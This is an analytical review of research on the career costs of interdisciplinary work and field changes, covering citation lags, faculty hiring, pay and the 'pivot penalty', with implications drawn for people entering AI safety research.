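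Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; first online November 2023) report much longer lags in *Delayed citation impact of interdisciplinary research*. They divided 16.5 million journal articles from 1970 to 2007 into three equal groups by how interdisciplinary they were, and averaged the citations in each group. Average citations peaked 3 years after publication in the least interdisciplinary group, 5 years after in the middle group and 7 years after in the most interdisciplinary group.

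The gap was smaller for individual articles. Citations to the least interdisciplinary 5% peaked after an average of 7.1 years, and citations to the most interdisciplinary 5% after 8.6 years. The gap between groups may have been larger because a few heavily cited articles can dominate a group average, and a slight change in a flat curve can move its peak by years. The individual figures leave out the 30% of articles that had no citations or no clear peak. After controls for journal, authors, institution and field, an interdisciplinarity score 0.10 higher delayed the peak by only about a month.

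The lag also varied widely between fields. In biology, highly interdisciplinary articles took 29% longer to peak than the least interdisciplinary ones. The difference was 22% in physics, 7% in chemistry and 3% in medicine.

Zhang and colleagues considered whether less famous authors or weaker journals caused the lag. They found it even among articles by prominent scientists in prestigious journals, so reputation can't explain all of it. Unusual combinations of references accounted for part of the lag, and it was smaller for large teams. Interdisciplinary articles also received fewer and later citations from their own field, while citations from other fields generally took longer to arrive. This is a problem for the author because colleagues in the home discipline, who usually make the hiring decision, may be the least impressed by the work.

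### A tenure decision in 2032

Suppose two psychologists start tenure-track posts in September 2026, and each publishes their most important paper in January 2028. One paper is pure psychology and the other combines psychology with machine learning. Their universities ask outside experts for opinions in the summer of 2031 and decide on tenure in the spring of 2032. If the papers follow Zhang and colleagues' group averages, citations to the psychology paper peak in 2031, when the experts review it, while citations to the mixed paper peak in 2035, three years after the decision. Many universities would be unwilling to wait that long. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) reports that 28 of the world's top 30 universities put significant emphasis on recent output in promotions, typically from the last three to five years.

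The example probably makes the problem look worse than it is. On the figures for individual papers, both papers' citations would peak after the decision, in 2035 and 2036, and the experts will see only the total so far. By Wang and colleagues' estimates, if the psychology paper has 40 citations after three years, a paper with one standard deviation more disparity has about 39. The main loss is that the later gain in citations will come too late to make up for a shorter list of publications, which might have 12 papers instead of 13 if Leahey and colleagues' 7.7% applies. Neither difference looks large enough to decide many cases, although a psychologist who combines more distant fields, or is unlucky, could lose much more. Of the most interdisciplinary articles in Zhang and colleagues' study, 7.2% were among the slowest 5% to peak.

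A first job usually depends even less on citations. A doctoral student who publishes in 2027 and applies for posts in autumn 2028 will have few of them, whatever the topic. At that stage, having one paper fewer probably hurts the student more than the delay in citations. Leahey and colleagues did not study tenure decisions, so all of this is inferred from papers and citations, and it leaves out people who stop publishing early.

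### Topics and references

All three studies score a paper by its references, while work from 2025 and 2026 also looks at its topic. In Xiang and colleagues' study of submissions, manuscripts on mixed topics were at a disadvantage unless their references were mixed as well. Journals that their publisher classed as interdisciplinary, or listed under several subjects, favoured both kinds of breadth. Each standard deviation increase in topic breadth reduced the chance of a favourable review by 0.4 percentage points, a third of its effect on acceptance, so editors may be responsible for part of the penalty.

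Liu and Rong (2026), in *Beyond citation-based metrics*, used a language model to compare the abstracts of 121,194 articles with the typical content of 19 disciplines. Their scores correlated only weakly, at about 0.34, with scores based on references. Articles with more interdisciplinary abstracts drew more citations, mainly when they connected distant fields. But when Liu and Rong included the reference-based scores in the same statistical model, the effect of the abstract turned negative, though not quite significantly. The articles in the sample average 370 citations each, far more than ordinary papers receive, so the results are weak evidence about the typical interdisciplinary paper.

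This newer work refines the earlier findings but doesn't overturn them, because it doesn't measure how many papers a scientist produces or how long citations take. It is useful in practice because authors can do something about the penalty for mixed topics. A psychologist who writes about AI systems can engage properly with both literatures and choose a journal that publishes such work, though neither step makes the research quicker.

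### Whether the lags apply to machine learning

None of these studies reports a lag for machine learning, so any estimate is an inference. The citation studies cover journal articles from 2007 or earlier, while machine learning now relies heavily on conferences and preprints, which avoid a long wait. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) places computer science among the slower fields for journal review and notes that job timelines can depend on the date of acceptance.

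Both studies measure the citation lag from publication, so faster publication would shorten it only if people also read and cite the work sooner. In machine learning they probably do. If citations to a typical machine learning paper peaked after two years, and the most interdisciplinary papers took about 20% longer, as in Zhang and colleagues' data as a whole, the extra delay would be about five months, which would rarely matter in a tenure review.

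Part of the lag comes from ideas moving slowly between fields, and psychologists may not read a preprint until long after it is posted. By then, machine-learning researchers may have moved on to different models and lost interest in the result. The paper could then miss early citations in one field and never get the late citations that interdisciplinary articles from 2001 received.

The productivity penalty seems more likely to apply to AI safety too. A preprint server doesn't help a computer scientist learn to design an experiment with human participants, or help two colleagues notice that they mean different things by "preference". Machine learning might be one of the open fields where the penalty is small. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) ranks it with computer vision as the most interdisciplinary of the AI subfields it covers. But the paper compares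 machine learning only with other parts of AI, so it doesn't show that machine learning is as open as the life sciences.

Much may depend on which department employs the researcher. A computer science department may accept conference papers as normal output and see citations within a year or two. A psychologist doing the same research in a psychology department may have to publish in journals, wait for reviewers, and convince colleagues who don't know the conferences.

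## Interdisciplinary PhDs in biomedicine and in faculty hiring

Leahey and colleagues mostly studied established scientists, whose records reveal little about people who gave up research early. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) instead traced the papers of 154,021 people who earned biomedical PhDs from 1970 to 2013. They scored each paper by the share of its references outside its main discipline. A biology paper with 50 references, 20 of them to other disciplines, scores 0.40, which is about average. The score uses 14 broad disciplines and, unlike the Rao-Stirling index, ignores how far apart they are. Each researcher's starting score is the median for the papers they published from five years before the PhD to one year after.

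### How long researchers kept publishing

Berkes and colleagues counted a publishing career as over when a researcher went five years without a paper. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% stopped publishing within about 8 years of the PhD. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers (below the top 10% but above the bottom 25% for interdisciplinarity), it took more than 20 years for half to stop. The rest of the top 10% and the most specialised quarter also stopped earlier than this middle group, so moderately interdisciplinary researchers had the longest publishing careers.

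The 8-year figure describes an extreme group, since the top 1% contains only about 1,500 people. Most exits came early, as researchers moved towards faculty posts and tenure reviews. Berkes and colleagues suspect that discipline-based departments and promotion rules push interdisciplinary researchers out. The curves can't confirm this because they show the fraction of each group still publishing, without adjusting for other differences between the groups.

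Differences in the number of early papers could explain early exits at both extremes of interdisciplinarity. A starting score based on one paper is more likely to be very high or very low than one based on the median of six. Doctoral students with one paper are probably also less likely to stay in research than those with six. The most interdisciplinary and most specialised groups may therefore contain many people who would have left anyway. Comparing researchers with the same number of early papers would show how much this matters.

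The data may also overstate how many interdisciplinary researchers stopped publishing. They come from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, so a biologist who switched to machine learning and published only at machine learning conferences could appear to have stopped.

Even when someone really does stop publishing, their career hasn't necessarily failed. A biologist who develops drugs at a company may publish nothing and still use their training every day. An AI safety funder would probably be pleased if a graduate went on to test models for a government institute, but this measure could count that graduate as a loss.

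### Specialists who broaden later

The researchers who kept publishing tended to move towards the median level of interdisciplinarity. Those who began above it became more specialised, mostly in the first few years after the PhD, while those who began below it quickly broadened. The broadening was larger, so researchers on average became more interdisciplinary with experience. New researchers were consistently more specialised than those already publishing, which means the overall growth in interdisciplinary work came from specialists who broadened.

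Some movement towards the middle would happen by chance, because unusual scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Berkes and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping researchers by their doctoral papers and tracking only their later ones. The pattern held when they allowed for people dropping out. It also held when they counted only papers with the researcher as first or last author, so it isn't just a result of joining other people's projects.

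Berkes and colleagues can't tell why specialists broadened. They may have waited until their jobs were secure, or their interests may have widened over time.

Citing more disciplines seems to be good for a paper. Berkes and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher and found that an interdisciplinarity score 0.10 higher lowered the risk of being in the least-cited quarter, with 11 citations or fewer, by about 1.2 percentage points. Most of this came from the difference between papers that cite only one discipline, which score zero, and papers that cite more than one. Papers with a score of zero were 18 points more likely to be in the bottom quarter. Apart from that difference, each extra 0.10 lowered the risk by only 0.4 points. Some of the zero-score papers may be short pieces with few references, which would probably attract few citations in any case.

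Starting interdisciplinary work late appears to be only a small disadvantage. A score 0.10 higher lowered the risk by 1.1 points for researchers who began as specialists, compared with about 1.25 points for those who began with more interdisciplinary work. Berkes and colleagues describe this difference as a disadvantage for the specialists.

These results give funders a reason to offer interdisciplinary training to postdoctoral or established researchers as well as doctoral students. They don't show that specialising first makes a career last longer, because researchers chose their own paths and only those who stayed in research had the chance to broaden.

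If interdisciplinary researchers do leave early, there may also be fewer of them to supervise students. Students of more interdisciplinary advisers did more interdisciplinary work, even in papers they wrote without the adviser. But Berkes and colleagues acknowledge that students who wanted to do such work may have sought out those advisers.

### Hiring by top universities

Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, studied 32,977 people who earned PhDs between 2005 and 2018 and then got tenure-track posts at 355 American universities. Each person's score was the median Rao-Stirling score of their doctoral papers. The researchers ranked universities within each subfield using data on where their graduates found faculty posts. They then used a statistical model to compare people with similar PhD university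 ranks, publications, citations and adviser records, among other things. The table shows how the odds of a post at a top 5% university changed when the score was 0.10 higher.

| Field | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Life and earth sciences | −13.1% |
| Biology and health | −12.4% |
| Physics and engineering | −11.2% |
| Social sciences | −10.5% |
| Mathematics and computing | no significant change |

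These are changes in odds, and few people get such posts. For a social scientist with a 5% chance, 10.5% lower odds would mean a chance of about 4.5%. The effect also shrank as Zheng and colleagues widened their definition of a top university from the top 5% to the top 20%.

The exception for mathematics and computing is encouraging for AI safety, but it did not hold for people with PhDs from top-ranked universities. Among them, greater breadth went with a lower chance of a top post in these fields too. Those universities train a large share of all professors, with 40% of the whole sample holding PhDs from the top 10% of universities in their subfield.

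Zheng and colleagues think top departments prefer candidates who resemble their existing staff. Professors at the highest-ranked universities were less interdisciplinary, and departments with more interdisciplinary professors tended to hire more interdisciplinary people (the correlation was 0.37 in the social sciences). At the top universities, specialised recruits also had reference lists closer to those of their new colleagues.

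This fits a preference for familiar work, but it doesn't prove that departments object to breadth. They may want people in certain specialities, some of which happen to cite fewer disciplines. A computer science department that wants another theorist, for example, will probably hire someone with a fairly narrow reference list.

The pattern matters especially for women, because their doctoral work was more interdisciplinary on average (0.45, compared with 0.41 for men). Zheng and colleagues found that in the life and earth sciences and in biology and health, women were more likely than men with similar records and similar breadth to get a post at a top 10% university.

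### Moving to another department

About 22% of the people in the sample got a post outside the subfield of their PhD, and the share was higher at top universities. Greater breadth lowered the chance of getting a top 10% post in the original field but had little effect on the chance of getting one in a different field. In the social sciences and in the life and earth sciences, breadth slightly raised the chance of moving to a top post in a distant field.

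This is probably because the two departments read the same record differently. If a psychologist's thesis papers cite a lot of machine learning, a psychology department may think the candidate has moved away from psychology, while a computer science department may take the citations as evidence that the candidate belongs there.

Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring* provides some support for this. They linked the degrees, jobs and publications of 107,039 American professors and found that 37% worked in a different field from their PhD, using a finer classification with 116 fields. But 77.5% of them did not change their research topic when they changed field. The largest group, 43%, had been publishing on the new department's topics before it hired them.

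Zheng and colleagues' more detailed results suggest that changing fields offers less protection from the penalty for breadth than it first appears. In separate analyses of each group, greater breadth lowered the odds of a top 10% post by about the same amount for people who moved to distant fields as for people who stayed, both in biology and health and in physics and engineering. The estimates for movers weren't statistically significant, but they were less precise because there were far fewer movers. In the social sciences, a breadth score 0.10 higher went with about 14% lower odds for people who moved to a neighbouring field, compared with 8% for those who stayed.

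Both sets of results can be true because interdisciplinary graduates are more likely to change fields. More of them therefore end up in departments outside their original field at every level, including the top, which can hide the disadvantage their breadth gives them when they apply there.

In Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's data, people who changed field also took longer to get their first tenure-track post, an average of 7.1 years after their final degree compared with 5.4 years for the others. They published 6.3% more in the five years after getting the post.

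Departments also differ in how often they hire from other fields. Computer science took 28% of its professors from other fields, but many of these were exchanges with closely related fields such as electrical engineering. Information science, a much smaller field, took 70% from other fields, so it may be a more realistic target for a psychologist who studies AI.

### Graduates without faculty posts

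Everyone in Zheng and colleagues' sample had a faculty job at an American university. The study leaves out people who looked for such a job and failed, as well as those who went to companies or moved abroad. Leaving them out could make it look like there is a penalty when there isn't.

A study of faculty alone could find that interdisciplinary graduates are less likely than specialists to work at top universities, even if both groups of graduates had the same chance of getting a post there. For example, if three of 100 graduates in each group got posts at top universities, but 30 specialists and 40 interdisciplinary graduates got faculty posts of any kind, then 10% of the specialist faculty would be at top universities, compared with 7.5% of the interdisciplinary faculty.

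Some evidence supports the first step in this example. In *Interdisciplinary research and the early career*, Millar (2013) used American surveys of people who earned science doctorates between 2004 and 2007. Those with interdisciplinary dissertations were more likely to get a job in academia, but among people who got one, having an interdisciplinary dissertation made no dramatic difference to the type of job. Graduates with interdisciplinary dissertations also had more publications, partly because they held different kinds of jobs.

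The bias could also lead Zheng and colleagues to underestimate the penalty. If interdisciplinary graduates have more trouble getting any faculty post, as one might guess from Berkes and colleagues' results, then the estimate leaves out the worst part of the penalty.

The same problem affects Zheng and colleagues' most hopeful result. Professors whose doctoral work was more interdisciplinary later published more, especially at top universities. In biology and health, an interdisciplinarity score 0.10 higher was associated with 0.74 more papers a year at top 10% universities ten years after the PhD, and 0.28 more elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues conclude that top universities may be missing productive researchers when they favour specialists. But if those universities demand more of interdisciplinary candidates, the few they hire will be unusually good, and their later success doesn't show how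 rejected candidates would have done.

The result also seems to contradict the productivity penalty that Leahey and colleagues found, but they measured the breadth of all of a person's papers, while this study measured only the breadth of their doctoral papers. A broad doctorate could help a researcher find more projects later, even if each interdisciplinary project takes longer.

### First jobs and pay

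Surveys of new graduates avoid part of this problem because they include people outside academia. Kniffin and Hanks (2017), in *Antecedents and near-term consequences for interdisciplinary dissertators*, used a survey of people who earned American doctorates in the year to June 2010. The survey asked graduates to name a second field if their dissertation was interdisciplinary. Among US citizens, those who named one expected to earn $57,304 in their first year, $1,086 (about 2%) less than those who did not.

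Postdoctoral jobs explain this gap. After controls for field and background, 41.7% of the interdisciplinary graduates took one, compared with 37.0% of the rest. Postdoctoral researchers earned roughly $22,000 less than people in other jobs, so the 4.7-point difference would lower the interdisciplinary graduates' average pay by about $1,050, nearly the whole gap. When Kniffin and Hanks included postdoctoral jobs in their model, the effect of an interdisciplinary dissertation on pay disappeared.

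Whether this is a bad outcome depends on why people took the jobs. A postdoctoral post is the normal route to a professorship in many sciences, but some people accept one after failing to get a permanent post. The survey doesn't distinguish these cases or measure ability or publications. Kniffin and Hanks note that Millar had not found more postdoctoral jobs among slightly earlier interdisciplinary graduates. They see a possible trend, though the recession might also have affected the class of 2010.

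In *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes*, Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues (2020) extended the work to about 688,000 doctorates from 2001 to 2016, with pay recorded from 2008. They separated people who combined two fields within one broad area, such as civil and mechanical engineering, from people who combined different areas, such as robotics and economics. The first group earned clearly less than single-field graduates, while the second earned about the same as them.

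The first group was also more likely to take postdoctoral jobs (51.9%) than the second group (41.8%) or single-field graduates (41.4%). Controlling for broad field and type of job narrowed the pay differences, so much of the apparent penalty probably reflects which subjects people combine and the kind of work those subjects lead to.

In the life sciences, mathematics and the humanities, where pay is lower, people who added a distant field tended to earn more than single-field graduates, while in engineering and business, where pay is higher, single-field graduates earned more. A biologist who learns some engineering may become eligible for better-paid jobs, but an engineer who learns some biology may not. People who add a distant field may also differ in ambition or ability, and Kniffin and colleagues say they can't establish cause.

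Their data are also weak evidence against the idea that interdisciplinary researchers in biomedicine stopped publishing early because companies offered them attractive jobs. Of interdisciplinary graduates, 14.8% went straight into industry, compared with 17.4% of single-field graduates, and one might expect the reverse if industry jobs were the reason. The evidence is weak because the survey covers all subjects and many people move to industry only after a postdoctoral job.

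Universities seem to pay people for their main subject. In *First Foot Forward*, Hanks, Kniffin and colleagues found no general pay premium for interdisciplinary graduates, and that academic employers, unlike others, particularly rewarded the primary discipline. A psychologist who learns machine learning and stays in a psychology department can probably expect a psychologist's salary.

Later in their careers, interdisciplinary researchers may be paid less but receive more research money. In a preliminary analysis of researchers at the University of Florida, *The interdisciplinarity dilemma* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2022) found that those who cited more disciplines had lower wages but more grants. These are only correlations from one university.

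### Early-career citations

Citations might help a young researcher persuade a sceptical department. Unger, Erhard and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance*, studied 4,003 physicists and 4,097 psychologists who earned American PhDs between 2008 and 2012. They counted the citations that each person's papers from the first six years after the PhD received within three years of publication. They measured interdisciplinarity by the subjects of the journals each person published in, rather than by the references in their papers. The table gives the approximate change in a person's citations for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure, among people with the same number of papers.

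| | Physicists | Psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| More subjects | +8% | +51% |
| More even spread across subjects | −29% | −28% |
| Greater distance between subjects | no significant effect | −10% |

Unger and colleagues found that, in both physics and psychology, young researchers who published in more subjects had more citations, and those who divided their papers more evenly among subjects had fewer. Distance between subjects hurt only the psychologists. These findings are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that interdisciplinary work helps young physicists and hurts young psychologists. To explain the difference, they suggest that physics has a common core of theory that makes unusual combinations easier to accept, while psychology consists of competing schools.

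The 51% gain for psychologists is probably unreliable. Psychologists with more papers tended strongly to cover more subjects (a correlation of 0.84), so the two effects are hard to separate. The effect of covering more subjects also changed when Unger and colleagues defined the early career differently.

Other studies also found a disadvantage to an even spread across disciplines, which makes the finding easier to believe. Fontana and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher at Florida, which removes fixed differences between people. Papers that cited more disciplines received more citations, while papers that divided their references evenly among disciplines received fewer, though from a wider range of disciplines. An even mixture may therefore spread ideas between fields but do less for its author's reputation. This strengthens the case for keeping a main discipline and borrowing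 from a second.

The penalty for distance may partly depend on timing. In Wang and colleagues' data, papers that combined distant fields were behind after about three years but ahead after thirteen. Unger and colleagues stopped counting after three years, so they would have missed any later recovery.

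## Researchers and students who change field

A psychologist who stops running experiments on people and starts building language models may never write an interdisciplinary paper. If their papers cite only psychology before the move and only machine learning after it, each paper has a Rao-Stirling score of 0. The psychologist has still made a pivot, or change of field, and has to learn a new literature and find new colleagues. Studies of breadth provide little information about such people, apart from the figures on professors who work outside the field of their PhD.

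AI safety relies on people who change field, because few universities offer a degree in the subject. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, many of them quite junior. A machine-learning graduate may need little retraining to move into AI safety, while an economist or a philosopher needs more.

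### Measuring a pivot

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, analysed 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. For each author of a paper, they counted how often the paper cited each journal, and compared this with the journals the same author had cited over the previous three years. Pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts:

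$$\text{pivot size} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the number of earlier references to journal $j$, and $b_j$ is the number in the new paper. The score is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of the earlier journals.

Suppose a psychologist's recent papers contain 80 references to a psychology journal and 60 to a statistics journal. The table shows four papers the psychologist might write next.

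| References in the next paper | Cosine similarity | Pivot size |
|---|---|---|
| 40 psychology, 30 statistics | (80 × 40 + 60 × 30) / (100 × 50) = 1 | 0 |
| 24 psychology, 18 statistics, 40 machine learning | (80 × 24 + 60 × 18) / (100 × 50) = 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30 psychology, 40 machine learning | (80 × 30) / (100 × 50) = 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 50 machine learning | 0 / (100 × 50) = 0 | 1 |

The last paper is the largest possible pivot, though it isn't interdisciplinary. If someone has cited psychology and machine learning equally for years, their next paper of the same kind is interdisciplinary but has a pivot size of 0.

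The measure does not account for how different two journals' subjects are. A psychologist who moves from journals about memory to journals about child development can score as high as one who moves to machine learning, so many large pivots in the data probably stay within one discipline. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis using each cited paper's field, from a set of 154, instead of its journal. Only 5% of papers then had a pivot size above 0.5, but larger pivots were still associated with lower impact.

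Three researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One had studied a related coronavirus in camels and scored 0.18. Another had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines and immune responses, and scored 0.51 for a paper on a COVID-19 vaccine. The third had mostly modelled urban crime and scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the disease's spread.

### The size of the pivot penalty

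Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This decline, called the pivot penalty, also appears in average citations, which were about 30% above the norm for the field and year for papers with the smallest pivots and 55% below it for those with the largest. Papers with larger pivots were hits less often in 93.5% of 153 fields, and the penalty has grown over time in most fields.

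Large pivots are also harder to publish. Among 1.07 million preprints posted from 2015 to 2018, those with the largest pivots reached publication 35% less often than those with the smallest. Nearly all of the smallest pivots eventually appeared, so roughly 65% of the largest did. If 2.2% of those became hits, only about 1.4% of all the largest pivots would. (The paper's supplement describes this as a further drop of two-thirds, but its own figures imply a drop of one-third.)

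The gap between 7.4% and 2.2% comes from comparing different people, and those who make large pivots may have had fewer hits anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same author, using 3.7 million records from 2005 to 2010. The chance of a hit was 7.5 percentage points lower at a pivot size of 1 than at 0 when comparing different people, but 4.1 points lower when comparing one person's papers. Differences between people therefore accounted for nearly half of the apparent penalty in this sample.

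The smaller number is the better guide for someone deciding whether to move, though it too describes an extreme move. When authors entered a new broad field (the data have 22), their average pivot size was about 0.7, compared with about 0.5 otherwise. Hill and colleagues estimate that this difference makes a hit roughly 40% less likely, a fall of about 2 percentage points, but they base the estimate on a comparison between different people. The result for one person's work implies that the same difference of 0.2 lowers the chance of a hit by about 0.8 percentage points. That may be slightly low for today, because the penalty has grown since 2010, but it is still well below 2 points.

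### Lost reputation or lost expertise

A newcomer may do badly because editors and reviewers in the new field don't know them. If this were the main cause, the penalty should mostly disappear among papers that the same person published in the same journal, since all of them got past similar editors and reviewers. But it fell only from 4.1 to 3.1 points. The journals that accept a person's papers therefore seem to explain about a quarter of the penalty within that person's work. Readers may also ignore an unfamiliar name, so reputation could matter more than this test suggests, but lost expertise is probably a large part of the problem.

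*Nature*, which published the study, responded with an editorial that, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, called for encouraging and celebrating a willingness to explore new fields. Celebration might help if reviewers are merely prejudiced against newcomers. If newcomers know too little about the new field, it would mainly produce more papers that few people cite, and funders would help more by paying for a year of learning.

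Hill and colleagues also looked for researchers who had to change direction for reasons outside their control. They found 18,505 authors who had cited a paper at least twice before a journal retracted it, and compared them with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points.

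This is good evidence that the penalty isn't just due to weaker researchers choosing to move, but a poor guide to its size. If the pivots caused the whole fall, the penalty for a pivot from 0 to 1 would be about 19 points, several times the usual estimate. Retractions can hurt in other ways, for example by ruining a half-finished project. Hill and colleagues applied the same method to 843 researchers who had relied on psychology findings that later failed to replicate. The resulting estimate was that a full pivot lowers the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. That estimate is very imprecise, but it also suggests that bad news about earlier research does damage unrelated to changing topic.

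### Moving to an urgent problem

People often enter AI safety because they think the problem is urgent, so researchers who turned to COVID-19 may be a better comparison than people whose old field collapsed. COVID-19 papers generally had more impact than other papers because so many people wanted the information, but their impact fell sharply the further the researchers had moved from their earlier work (summarised in Nature Asia, 2025).

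Papers from 2020 had not had enough time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by how often its journal had published hits in the past. On this measure, the penalty appeared in 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers from the same year.

A crime modeller could therefore gain from working on COVID-19 and still have less impact than a virologist. An economist who enters AI safety might be in the same position. The pivot penalty shows that they'll probably have less impact than someone already close to the subject, but not that they should have stayed in economics. They may gain less from the move than the crime modeller did, because few AI safety papers will attract as much attention as research on a pandemic did. But their penalty may also be smaller, because someone entering AI safety can usually take longer to prepare than researchers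 could in 2020.

### Collaborators and grants

Researchers who moved to COVID-19 seem to have thought collaboration would help. Their papers averaged 1.5 more authors than was normal in their fields, and they worked with new co-authors unusually often. Hill and colleagues found that larger teams and teams with new co-authors had more impact overall, but that among these teams, too, papers with larger pivots had less impact.

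This doesn't rule out a benefit from the right collaborator. A psychologist's new co-author might be another psychologist who knows no more about machine learning than they do. In Petersen and colleagues' study of brain science, mixing distant topics helped only authors who had a colleague from the other discipline. A new co-author who already works in the new field is probably more useful than one who only shares the workload.

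The penalty persisted even among papers that acknowledged a grant. Papers with larger pivots were less likely to acknowledge one, as one would expect if funders mostly pay for work that applicants have already shown they can do. These were mostly ordinary research grants, which may leave little time for learning a new subject, so the result is weak evidence about fellowships that pay people to retrain. The penalty also remained substantial after Hill and colleagues controlled for funding, team size, new co-authors, career stage and earlier impact together.

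The evidence is mixed on whether researchers adapt more easily early in their careers. Among everyone who published a paper in 2010, the penalty grew slightly with each year of experience. But when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, and included only people with exactly five papers in the previous three years, the estimated penalty was largest among researchers one to three years into their careers (5.0 points, compared with 3.1 points after ten years or more). That difference is small enough to be due to chance, and researchers who publish five papers that early are not typical.

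### Changing subject before a PhD

Hill and colleagues included only people with at least five papers, so they can't show what happens to students who change subject before they publish anything. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) covers 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large public university in the United States from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of the applications, the applicant's latest degree was in a different subject from the programme.

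The distance between two subjects is based on the words in published abstracts from each. It is 0.07 from computer hardware to theoretical computer science, 0.32 from physics to astronomy, and 0.64 from psychology to neuroscience. The average pivot was 0.305, slightly less than the distance from physics to astronomy.

An average pivot was associated with a 0.80-percentage-point lower chance of admission, from a base of 15.0%, or about 142 places per 1,000 applicants instead of 150. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4 points. Xiang, David and colleagues compared people who applied to the same programme in the same year, and controlled for grades, test scores, the rank of their previous university and other differences. The controls matter because applicants who changed subject had slightly lower grades.

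This penalty is small, about the same as having a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Applicants who took part in an organised undergraduate research programme had an 8.1-point higher chance of admission, ten times the size of the penalty. Some of that advantage must come from the kind of student who gets into such programmes. Still, a student who wants to change subject would do better to look for research experience than to worry about the name of their degree.

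Leaving their subject at all may matter more to admissions committees than how far applicants go. In the raw admission rates, applicants with smaller than average pivots had a 1.4-point lower chance of admission than people who stayed in their subject, and those with larger pivots had a 1.2-point lower chance. The statistical model assumes that the penalty rises steadily with distance, which doesn't fit these rates well, so its estimate of about 1.7 points for a move from psychology to neuroscience is uncertain.

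People who change subject might also differ in ways that an application doesn't record. Some applicants applied to several programmes in the same year, which let Xiang, David and colleagues compare the same person's chances at programmes closer to and further from their previous subject. The estimated penalty for an average pivot was about 0.6 points, but wasn't statistically significant. It was significant when they used a yes-or-no measure of changing subject, or a measure based on how often applicants made each move.

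### Graduation, papers and citations

Among students who enrolled, an average pivot was associated with a 10.7% lower graduation hazard. If 30% of sixth-year students who stayed in their subject graduate that year, about 27% of those who made an average pivot would. The plausible range for the reduction is wide, from 1% to 19%. The estimate also doesn't separate students who needed an extra year from students who never finished. That difference matters a lot to the student, because an extra year of courses in the new subject might be worthwhile.

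Xiang, David and colleagues found no detectable difference in papers or citations. Their results are compatible with anything from 2% fewer to 19% more papers for an average pivot, and from 17% fewer to 10% more citations, so the groups may not have done equally well. If pivoting were risky but occasionally very successful, students who changed subject might be more likely to be in the top 20% of their cohort, but the study found no reliable sign of this.

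The publication records are rough. Xiang, David and colleagues matched students to a database by name and counted the 28.4% of students with no match as having published nothing. Some of those students may have published under another name.

Selection could hide part of the disadvantage of changing field, as it could in faculty hiring, because the applicants from other subjects who get in may be unusually capable. For this reason, Xiang, David and colleagues think the true penalties after enrolment are probably larger than those they measured. All their data come from one university, and they warn that less competitive universities may treat such applicants more leniently.

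### Recommenders and mentors in the new field

The most useful result for applicants, though one of the least certain, is that a letter from someone who has published in the target field may help them change field. For example, a computer scientist's letter may help a psychologist get into a computer science programme. For people without such a recommender, an average pivot was associated with a 1.1-point lower chance of admission, compared with 0.3 points for people with one. This difference was statistically significant under the two alternative measures of distance but not under the main one, so the evidence is only suggestive.

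Even if the difference is real, the letter may not be the cause. A psychologist who can get one has usually taken a course or worked on a project with the person who wrote it, and so may know more computer science than other psychologists. If that explains the difference, the result is still useful to students, since it means they should get the experience as well as the letter.

In *Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?*, Arts and Fleming (2018) studied inventors outside universities who explored new fields. Such a move can expose people to fresh ideas, but it also leaves them without their old expertise. Xiang, David and colleagues cite this work as evidence that ties to experts in the new field can reduce the penalty for changing fields.

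Some AI safety funders already offer such ties. UK AISI gives its grant recipients access to an alignment researcher who can discuss ideas with them throughout the project. It also helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans before the final review. This support seems sensible for a mathematician or economist new to the subject, though it would be hard to provide for everyone. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise the many junior people entering the field. If people need expert help to change fields successfully, recruiting more newcomers without more mentors could make each newcomer less likely to succeed.

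### What the penalties mean for AI safety

Hill and colleagues' measure works badly in parts of computer science because publication databases often treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. A machine-learning researcher who cites a conference's 2025 proceedings instead of its 2024 proceedings may therefore seem to have changed direction. Hill and colleagues suggest this as a reason that distributed computing and computer hardware showed a slight advantage for larger pivots. The larger computer science fields showed the usual penalty, so AI safety probably has one too, but the size of that penalty is hard to guess.

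Citations may also leave out much of what a newcomer adds to a small field. Suppose an AI safety group has fifty people who can train models and nobody who can design a survey. The first survey researcher to join could improve many of the group's projects, even if their own papers never come near the top 5% by citations. A hit rate compares a person's papers with all the others in a large field, but a funder may care more about whether the group can now answer a question that it couldn't before. A hit rate can also overstate a newcomer's contribution, because it leaves out the time colleagues spend teaching them.

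Neither study shows what would have happened to the same people if they had stayed in their field. Comparing papers by the same author doesn't solve this, because people may move when their old work is going badly. Looking at researchers who moved because of retractions avoids that problem, since they had little choice. Most people who enter AI safety, however, can choose whether to move and how much of their old work to keep.

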